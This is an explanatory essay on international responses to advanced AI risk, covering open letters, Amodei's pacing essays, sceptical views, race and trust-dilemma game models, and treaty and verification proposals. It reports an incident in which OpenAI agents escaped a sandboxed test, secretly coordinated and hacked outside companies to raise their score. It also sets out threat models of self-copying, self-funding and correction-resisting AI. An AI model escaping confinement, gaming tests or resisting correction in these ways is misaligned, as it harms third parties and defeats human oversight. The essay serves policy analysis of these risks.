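# Calls for an international response to advanced AI, and how politicians in London and Washington have taken up the warning

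## What is the warning, and who has put it to governments?

Since 2023, AI researchers, campaigners and several heads of companies that build AI have warned governments that systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause anything from large-scale damage to human extinction. Some of those giving the warning want governments to prohibit the most capable systems, while others want developers to build them more slowly. Other specialists think the danger is remote or that the warning is based on a misunderstanding of the technology.

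### The terms and the argument

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the companies that build them. *Superintelligence*, or ASI, means AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), an open letter, defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Journalists have used looser definitions. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as AI "vastly more capable than humans", and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) as a hypothetical stage at which AI outperforms the best human minds. If a law banned superintelligence, its definition would determine which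 models a company may build.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI building more capable AI with little or no human involvement. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that each generation could then build the next faster than people could on their own. *Misalignment* is the risk that a system's goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that appear only when the system has more autonomy.

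With these terms the argument from capability to catastrophe runs as follows.

1. Companies keep making frontier models more capable, and many of the leading ones have superintelligence as their stated goal.
2. The models already do part of the work of AI research. If they come to do most of it, capability could rise faster than people can study or correct the results.
3. Developers cannot yet reliably give a system the goals they intend, and a fault may stay hidden until the system has more ability or more freedom to act.
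4. A system with the wrong goal would tend to resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and commands more resources. If it also surpassed people at hacking, science and persuasion, it could do damage on any scale, up to extinction.
5. Competition keeps companies and states from stopping in time, since whoever slows down alone expects a rival to get ahead. This is the *race dynamic*.

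The steps of the warning closest to catastrophe have the least evidence. There is no serious dispute that AI does much of the programming at AI companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a June 2026 essay that models had gone in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). AI systems have also shown misaligned behaviour in tests and, in 2026, outside them. There is no example of a system that people have permanently failed to stop, so that part of the case rests on extrapolation from weaker systems.

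### The public warnings, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, circulated a letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training, which Silicon Valley ignored, according to Semafor. On 30 May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", in the same class as work against pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who hold the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong.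 DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the organisers wrote in their preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to open up discussion. The signers asked for no law or limit, which helps to explain why the heads of rival companies could all sign.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, calls for a legal "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports more than 700 signers at the launch, and the total had passed 50,000 by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along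 with some less expected people. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, named Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; and five Nobel laureates. Other campaigns made similar requests to governments around the same time, including the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025 and a public statement by the campaign group ControlAI, whose signers ask their own government for binding rules "to prevent the development of dangerous AI models".

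Until July 2026 a minister could treat loss of control as a thought experiment, but that month gave politicians a real case to point to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a locked environment during an internal test of hacking skill and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on the test. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and close to 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said that it forced OpenAI to pause its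 own model training. Amodei later wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signers at first and soon more than 1,200. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to deliberately pace that progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

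The number of signers overstates how much they agreed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form such tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", without committing to a date, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

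On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for an immediate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. The second was the Hugging Face breach, which had shown him what a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents this as a worry rather than a calculation.

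He also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones; it would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, he argues, are rich material for such research, so that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

- companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that others can check whether they keep their safety promises;
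- companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from government where the law stands in the way;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei added that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* set out this condition along with the chip export restrictions he backs. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI all expressed support within days. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) was more critical. The essay appeared just as an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, charging that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae observed that Amodei shared Coxon's diagnosis but committed his company only to letting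 others look inside it, while any actual slowdown depended on everyone else.

His second essay, of 30 November 2026, answers part of that complaint. Anthropic had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, in order to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also outlined a law for frontier developers, whose five principles Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out in detail:

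- developers assess risks when they begin to train a frontier model or to use it internally, and not just before release;
- a government body, or a third party that it accredits, tests and audits the models, and the authorities can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk;
- independent evaluators work inside the companies;
- a company waits some 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation;
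- the authorities can stop the training or release of a model whose safeguards do not match its capabilities.

Anthropic is trying out its own wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei would write into law.

### A ban or a slower pace

Those who want a ban and those who want a slower pace mostly agree about the problem. Amodei rejects a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Supporters of a ban say that developers cannot, or at least that nobody has shown they can. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who have proposed a US law against superintelligence, want a permanent ban. This goes further than the Statement on Superintelligence, which sets two conditions for lifting one. Sanders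 said that easing off the accelerator is not enough when you are racing towards a cliff, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Specialists in AI safety made more specific objections in the same article. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said the proposed waiting periods were too short to stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argued that case-by-case approval must fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably predict what a model may do later. The disagreement seems to depend on whether evaluators can recognise a dangerous model before it does harm. Time and the power to block a model are valuable if they can, but otherwise a dangerous model goes ahead with official approval.

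Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who wants stronger measures, pointed out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, written as thezvi, that fear of authoritarian states is an objection only to a one-sided pause. He asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. He also reported that the companies had not, in practice, given evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised.

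Some observers doubt that anyone can control the speed of AI development. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie told Das (2026), in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*, that people who think so are "just deluding themselves". His doubt is about the remedy and does not address how large the danger is.

### Is the risk real?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, rejects an early premise of the argument. He argues that language models, which learn to predict text, lack a working model of the physical world and cannot plan well, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also does not think that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI as a threat to human existence was "complete B.S."

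Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares much of LeCun's low opinion of language models and has long argued that adding computing power will not make them reliable reasoners. He is among those who doubt that superintelligence will come soon, but he signed the March 2023 letter and has called for an international agency for AI. He sees the wide use of an unreliable system as itself a reason to regulate.

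The most developed alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and argue that a laboratory advance changes little until people build products on it. Organisations then take years or decades to rearrange their work around those products, and they move most slowly where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, because a system can be very capable and still control nothing if people don't give it access and authority. They therefore think people can keep control by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on a system's access. They want governments to strengthen society's ability to absorb shocks and to be wary of confining AI to a few companies, since that concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

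The Hugging Face breach a year later offers some evidence for both sides. OpenAI's confinement failed and the agents obtained access that no one had granted them, which counts against the claim that power comes only from human permission. But Nolan reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, so ordinary security work was effective in this case. Amodei replies that the harmlessness of a weak swarm should not reassure anyone.

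Surveys confirm that specialists disagree widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI leads to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but more than a third gave at least 10%. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records. Months of discussion between the two groups barely narrowed the gap. All of these estimates predate the models and incidents of 2026, and small changes in a question's wording can change them considerably, so they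 are better evidence of disagreement than of the size of the risk.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Bengio, came out in February, five months before the breach. The report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also noted that experts disagree on how likely a loss of control is.

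Those who warn have two replies to all this. Amodei's is that the risk has no fixed size, because it depends on how carefully people build and govern the systems. The other, which thezvi makes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, is that a person can support the employees' letter while doubting the stronger claims, because its signers ask only for the means to slow down if the need arises. This is a good argument for governments to prepare, but it doesn't justify a ban, which would give up the benefits of the technology now and whose supporters therefore have to prove more.

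### The charge of self-interest

LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in October 2023 of lobbying for *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that serve the regulated companies and keep smaller rivals out. Meta, his employer, had its own commercial reasons to oppose such rules. The accusation has grown with the sums involved. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that when Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Anthropic had already filed confidential draft papers for a sale of shares, and xAI, whose head endorsed the essay, had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the second essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. A warning that a product may be dangerously powerful also implies that it is powerful.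 Mynavi News reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on the day of the second essay, after investors read in it that Claude, Anthropic's model, had helped the company replace outside software faster.

A slower pace could also benefit whoever is ahead. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. The piece also quoted the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which saw Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies".

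Self-interest cannot account for the whole warning. Hinton and Bengio have no frontier company to promote, Coxon gave up his job, and a six-week delay is a disadvantage in a race where, by Amodei's account, the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Although a motive does not settle whether a claim is true, it gives legislators a reason to compare what a company's head writes with what its lobbyists support. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI made that comparison, Common Dreams reported. He called the November essay very good, but pointed out that Anthropic had so far backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only where catastrophic harm was imminent. He proposed writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

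## Why do advocates say that no country can deal with the risk alone?

The strong American law that Amodei outlined would still be the law of one country, and his plan ends with coordination between governments. Many supporters of a ban say that only an international agreement can work. The case for this rests on three arguments: a loss of control in one country could harm people everywhere, a government has little power over developers abroad, and a state that restrains its own companies fears that a rival will overtake it. The strength of these arguments varies considerably between countries.

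### Harm that crosses borders

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that loses control of its AI while rushing to get ahead endangers every other state. It describes how an escaped system might copy itself into data centres around the world and fund itself with stolen cryptocurrency, as North Korea's hackers already do for their government. Nothing on that scale has happened, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did get from their developer's machines into another company's, and the same methods work on computers abroad.

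This gives every government a stake in what the leading developers do, but it does not show that every government must act. A system to deflect asteroids would protect the whole world, yet one country would have good reason to pay for it alone. The argument also applies only to the gravest harms. When a hiring program discriminates or a chatbot gives bad medical advice, most victims live in the country where the product is used, and regulators there can deal with it.

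### Developers beyond a government's reach

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, with its headquarters in London but an American owner. Any government can set conditions for products sold in its market, as the European Union does for foreign AI companies through its AI Act. However, conditions on sale come too late if people lose control of a model while its developer is still training or testing it. No British or French rule about products would have applied to the test behind the Hugging Face breach.

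Strict rules in one country may also push AI development to others. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett describes how countries that cut emissions raise their own industry's costs, so production moves to countries that do not, and emissions there go up. Companies cannot move large data centres, but strict rules could similarly lead them to build new ones in other countries.

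This argument is strong for Britain, because Parliament cannot stop a training run in California. It is much weaker for the United States, which has legal authority over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. An American politician who says domestic law is not enough must be thinking mainly of China and the fear that it will overtake the United States.

### How a race wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned that fear into a simple mathematical model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

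A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another number, μ, is how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, skimping on safety is the main way to win.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a little safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds a risk of disaster of ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The probability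 of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*). With μ = 1 and the greatest enmity (*e* = 1), it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero.

More surprisingly, knowing about capabilities raises the chance of disaster with two hostile teams from 50% to about 67% in the formulas, whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

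In this simplified model, each team chooses its level of safety once, and only the winner's finished AI can cause a disaster, not a test along the way. A repeated game gives a better idea of how developers might drift into danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses one in which the unsafe choice scores higher in every round, with 2.4 points instead of 1 against a safe player and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a final disaster. Both would therefore do better by being safe once the risk of disaster passes about 13%, but neither has a reason to change in any individual round.

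### A worked example

The numbers in the following example are only illustrative. Two states each choose to race or to hold back. Without a catastrophe, each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by 20, whoever causes it. Its probability is *p* if one state races, 1.2*p* if both do, and zero if neither does. A state's expected payoff is its payoff without a catastrophe minus 20 times the probability of one.

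| This state | The other state | No catastrophe | Expected, *p* = 2% | Expected, *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| races | holds back | 4 | 3.60 | 2.00 |
| holds back | races | 1 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| races | races | 2 | 1.52 | −0.40 |

At 2%, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. If the other holds back, racing yields 3.60 instead of 3, and if the other races, it yields 1.52 instead of 0.60. So both race and get 1.52 each, about half of the 3 they would each have had if both had held back. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and people who call a race inevitable usually have it in mind.

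At 10%, a state's best choice depends on what the other state does. If the other holds back, a state gets 3 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If the other races, it gets −0.40 by racing too and −1 by holding back. It is stable for both to hold back or for both to race, so which outcome they reach depends on trust. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*.

Once the risk reaches 5%, a state no longer gains by racing while its rival holds back. Above 25%, it does best to hold back even if its rival races. Between those levels, it needs some trust that its rival will hold back too, but the more dangerous both sides believe the race to be, the less trust they need. At 6%, a state should hold back only if it is about 79% sure that its rival will, while at 10% it should do so if it sees at least a 37.5% chance.

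That only works if both states share the belief. Suppose one state puts the risk at 10% and the other at 2%. The less worried state races regardless. The more worried state expects this and races too, since −0.40 is better than −1, even though it expects a bad outcome. The same happens if both put the risk at 10% but each thinks the other puts it at 2%. A government that takes the danger seriously therefore has a reason to show its concern and to persuade its rival.

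Beliefs about the size of the catastrophe matter just as much. If its harm were set at 200 instead of 20, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of 0.5%, and restraint would be the best choice against any rival at 2.5%. Specialists' published estimates of the risk differ enough that two reasonable governments could fall on different sides of such a threshold.

### How well the example fits the world

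More elaborate models produce a similar pattern. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers a state that sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence in a way that threatens human survival, and concludes that a race under those conditions is a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, racing and pacing are both equilibria when it is moderate, and pacing is the only equilibrium when it is high.

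So rivals might restrain themselves without a treaty or a government if they are frightened enough. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Faster safety research helps, but in their model it never quite removes the possibility of a race.

They also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product is more tempted to cheat, because it can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge is dangerous, but their teams choose once and cannot react, so they can use knowledge only to decide when to gamble. Rivals that can respond to each other can also use it to make their restraint conditional on the other's. Real companies and states can respond, which is a point in favour of openness about what developers have built. Whether parties to an agreement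 could check on one another is a separate and harder problem.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply the reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. They assume that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, and ask how bad the catastrophe must be, compared with the value of winning, for a pause to serve a state's own interest. If the perceived harm is great enough, both states pause without needing to trust each other. If it is small, both race, especially when they are almost level. In a third case, which the worked example leaves out because its two states are equals, the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

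Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban. They concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but argue that it is growing because people take the danger more seriously. Their evidence for this is largely open letters and opinion polls. In their model, however, only the beliefs of the leaders of the United States and China matter, and letters and polls are weak evidence of those.

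Research on climate treaties gives another reason for caution. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports an experiment in which the fear of crossing a dangerous threshold turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and collective action became almost certain. But Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, finds that this depends on knowing where the threshold is. Countries can still cooperate when they are unsure how bad the catastrophe will be, but coordination typically collapses when they are unsure where the threshold lies, because each hopes that emitting a little more will do no harm. Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of an AI system, so AI looks like the case in which coordination collapses. I think this is the most serious weakness in the hopeful models.

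### Which states would have to take part

Restraint may have to be mutual without including every country. Barrett sorts *global public goods*, benefits that reach every country whether or not it helps pay for them, by who has to supply them. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, he writes that eradicating polio depends on the country that does least, because the disease survives if a single country fails. A new vaccine needs only one country to succeed. Limiting greenhouse gases depends on the total cut, wherever it happens. His later book adds mutual restraint, where countries have to refrain from something, such as using nuclear weapons.

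The research group AI Impacts (2016) applied this scheme to superintelligence. Finding out how to control such a system is like finding a vaccine, since one country's researchers could do it for everyone. Preventing a race takes mutual restraint by the states able to build such a system, at present mainly the United States and China. Neither can therefore remove the danger alone, as advocates say, but that doesn't mean some 190 governments must agree first. As chips and training methods improve, however, more states and companies could build a dangerous model. Safety would then depend on the least careful of them, just as eradicating polio depends on the country that does least to stop it.

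Barrett also explains why agreements are easier to enforce in a small group. No world government enforces agreements between states, so the members need a threat that would hurt an offender and that they would carry out. Two states can each threaten to resume racing if the other does. In a large group, a severe punishment tends to hurt the countries that impose it, so the threat is less believable.

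Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, summarises Barrett's favourite contrast, between the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Montreal imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out, and almost every country joined. Kyoto applied to only 38 wealthy countries and let more than 150 others benefit without contributing. Anomaly adds that industry had cheap substitutes for the chemicals that destroy ozone, while clean energy was expensive. AI is closer to energy in this respect, because the most capable models have no cheap substitute.

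### Could one or two governments do it through companies and chips?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, which gave the states that secured it the power to make rules and limit the spread of weapons. A single company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, so Washington and a few allies could in principle slow most of the world's frontier development.

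This is a good objection to the claim that nothing works without a global treaty. But control over chips would weaken as China builds up its own chip industry and developers learn to do more with less computing power. A spy who steals a finished model also avoids the cost of training one. Chip controls could give the United States time to negotiate, but they would not give China a reason to stop, and Beijing would have little reason to see them as shared restraint.

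### Would an American lead be safer?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for a race before arguing against it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive field. Supporters of a race assume that someone can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it could dominate other states, that it matters enormously who does, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. They add that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, so slower AI progress would also slow safety research. On these assumptions, a one-sided pause looks reckless. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, objected that it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

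The race model gives this view some support. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so a large lead is safer than a narrow one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a large lead would be hard to keep. AI companies cannot stop a determined state from stealing their models, and a rival who feared domination might sabotage or bomb a data centre. The winner would also have to control the AI it had built, and rushing makes that less likely. A state that races may also convince its opponent to race. Their claim in July 2025 that no such race was under way is harder to defend after the acceleration Amodei described a year later.

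America's lead over China also doesn't give any one American developer time for extra precautions, because the top companies are too evenly matched. The lead would make anyone safer only if Washington required all of them to use it for precautions, so even the argument for staying ahead of China depends on domestic rules.

### Does waiting for the world excuse delay at home?

A government that calls the problem international can use this as a reason to do little itself. In September 2026 Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, asked British ministers what talks they were holding about an international regulatory approach to superintelligence. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described how existing regulators oversee AI at the point of use and how Britain exchanges information with partner countries, but it mentioned no talks about rules.

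None of the three arguments justifies waiting. Barrett observes that the first steps towards a shared good often require almost no sacrifice from a country and benefit it somewhat even if nobody follows. Safety tests, incident reports and protection against theft are probably steps of this kind, but a complete stop to training is not. Any agreement also depends on domestic law, because a government that has no legal power to stop its own companies cannot credibly promise other states that those companies will stop. Burdensome limits in one country may still drive the work abroad, so the case for going first is strongest for measures that require little sacrifice and for powers that a government creates but does not yet use.

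### Deterrence instead of agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium could last, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and, without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They also reject a single American project to reach superintelligence first, because satellites would spot it and rivals would respond. They expect *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, named after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project, first by spying and covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by missiles. They think the great powers are already in this position and that it requires no lengthy treaty negotiations.

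Deterrence changes the payoffs in the worked example. At a risk of 2%, a state that races alone gets 0.60 more than it would by holding back. If it expected to lose more than that through sabotage, it would do better to hold back too. Trade sanctions like those in the Montreal Protocol could have the same effect. *The Manhattan Trap*, however, argues that no realistic commitment between states could change their payoffs when survival is at stake.

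Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take deterrence seriously but think it is fragile. If companies learn to defend their data centres against hackers, governments will be able to threaten them only with missiles, and bad intelligence might lead a government to hit the wrong building. Deterrence also depends on a shared belief, just as restraint does, because each side must already believe that the other would strike. It is also temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let a state do without the huge data centres that make easy targets. They admit that an open race could lead to war too, and they do not settle whether the race or deterrence is more dangerous.

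The Hugging Face breach exposed another gap in deterrence. MAIM is meant to deter governments that deliberately seek dominance, and no foreign power would have had a reason to sabotage a company's routine test beforehand. Even for the deliberate cases, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on the steps of escalation, open data centres to inspection and promise not to fortify them. States that wanted stable deterrence would therefore have to negotiate much of what a treaty would contain.

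## What would an international agreement contain, and could it be checked?

Proposals for an international agreement on AI range from an exchange of test results to a ban on superintelligence, enforced by military force as a last resort. The stricter ones depend on *verification*, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines as checking whether a claim is true, such as a state's claim that it has kept to the rules. Inspectors could use existing methods to find and watch the largest data centres. Small hidden sites and forbidden research are much harder to detect, and the strictest proposals require control of both.

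### From shared information to a ban

The mildest kind of agreement would forbid very little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) outline one, as the first two stages towards a much stricter treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants the world to stop building towards superintelligence. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. In the second, they would send each other confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs.

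The same channel could also carry shared safety tests and incident reports. Without those reports, a foreign government might mistake a runaway test for a deliberate attack after something like the Hugging Face breach. This kind of agreement needs little trust, but it would not restrict what companies build.

Agreed prohibitions, or *red lines*, go further. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025, asks governments to agree on some by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed, according to the OECD. The encyclopedia entry *Global call for AI red lines* notes that the call leaves the choice of red lines to governments, though it asks for an independent body to put them into effect. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* lists some candidates: no AI system may copy itself or significantly improve itself without explicit human permission, none may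 help to develop weapons of mass destruction, and people must be able to shut a system down immediately if they lose control.

Some rules, such as one against uncontrolled cyber agents, concern what a system does, so a developer may learn that it has broken one only after building the system. OpenAI's agents would have broken that rule during a private test, and the victim noticed before OpenAI did.

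A *conditional* treaty lets development continue until danger signs appear. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes one in which oversight starts above a certain amount of training compute. Developers would then have to pass audits of their models and their information security, as the summary *New AI safety treaty paper out* explains, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk became unacceptable. Such a treaty gives up less than a ban if the danger never comes. But it relies on auditors recognising a dangerous model in time, the same weakness that critics found in Amodei's waiting periods. Scher and colleagues point out that once a company has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments must control how people use it as well as what others train.

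The idea of a worldwide limit on training predates all of these. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI development above an agreed amount of computing power and negotiating an international agency to enforce the ban. Andrea Miotti later founded ControlAI, whose plan *A Narrow Path* aims to keep the world safe from superintelligence for at least 20 years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals. The measures it lists from Miotti's later work with colleagues include developer licences, official approval before training and kill switches for chips. ControlAI wants states to coordinate such rules and warns that it is dangerous for some states to impose them on others. The MIRI draft has the same goal but specifies how its members may use force.

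| Proposal | What it forbids | Threshold | Who checks | Penalty | States that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information | First use of AI in cyberattacks on vital infrastructure | Notice of large training runs | Each state for itself | None | Can join the exchange later |
| Red lines | Uses and behaviour that governments choose | Conduct, not computing power | An independent body | Not fixed in the call | Loss of market access, in a version by IDAIS, a forum of Chinese and Western scientists |
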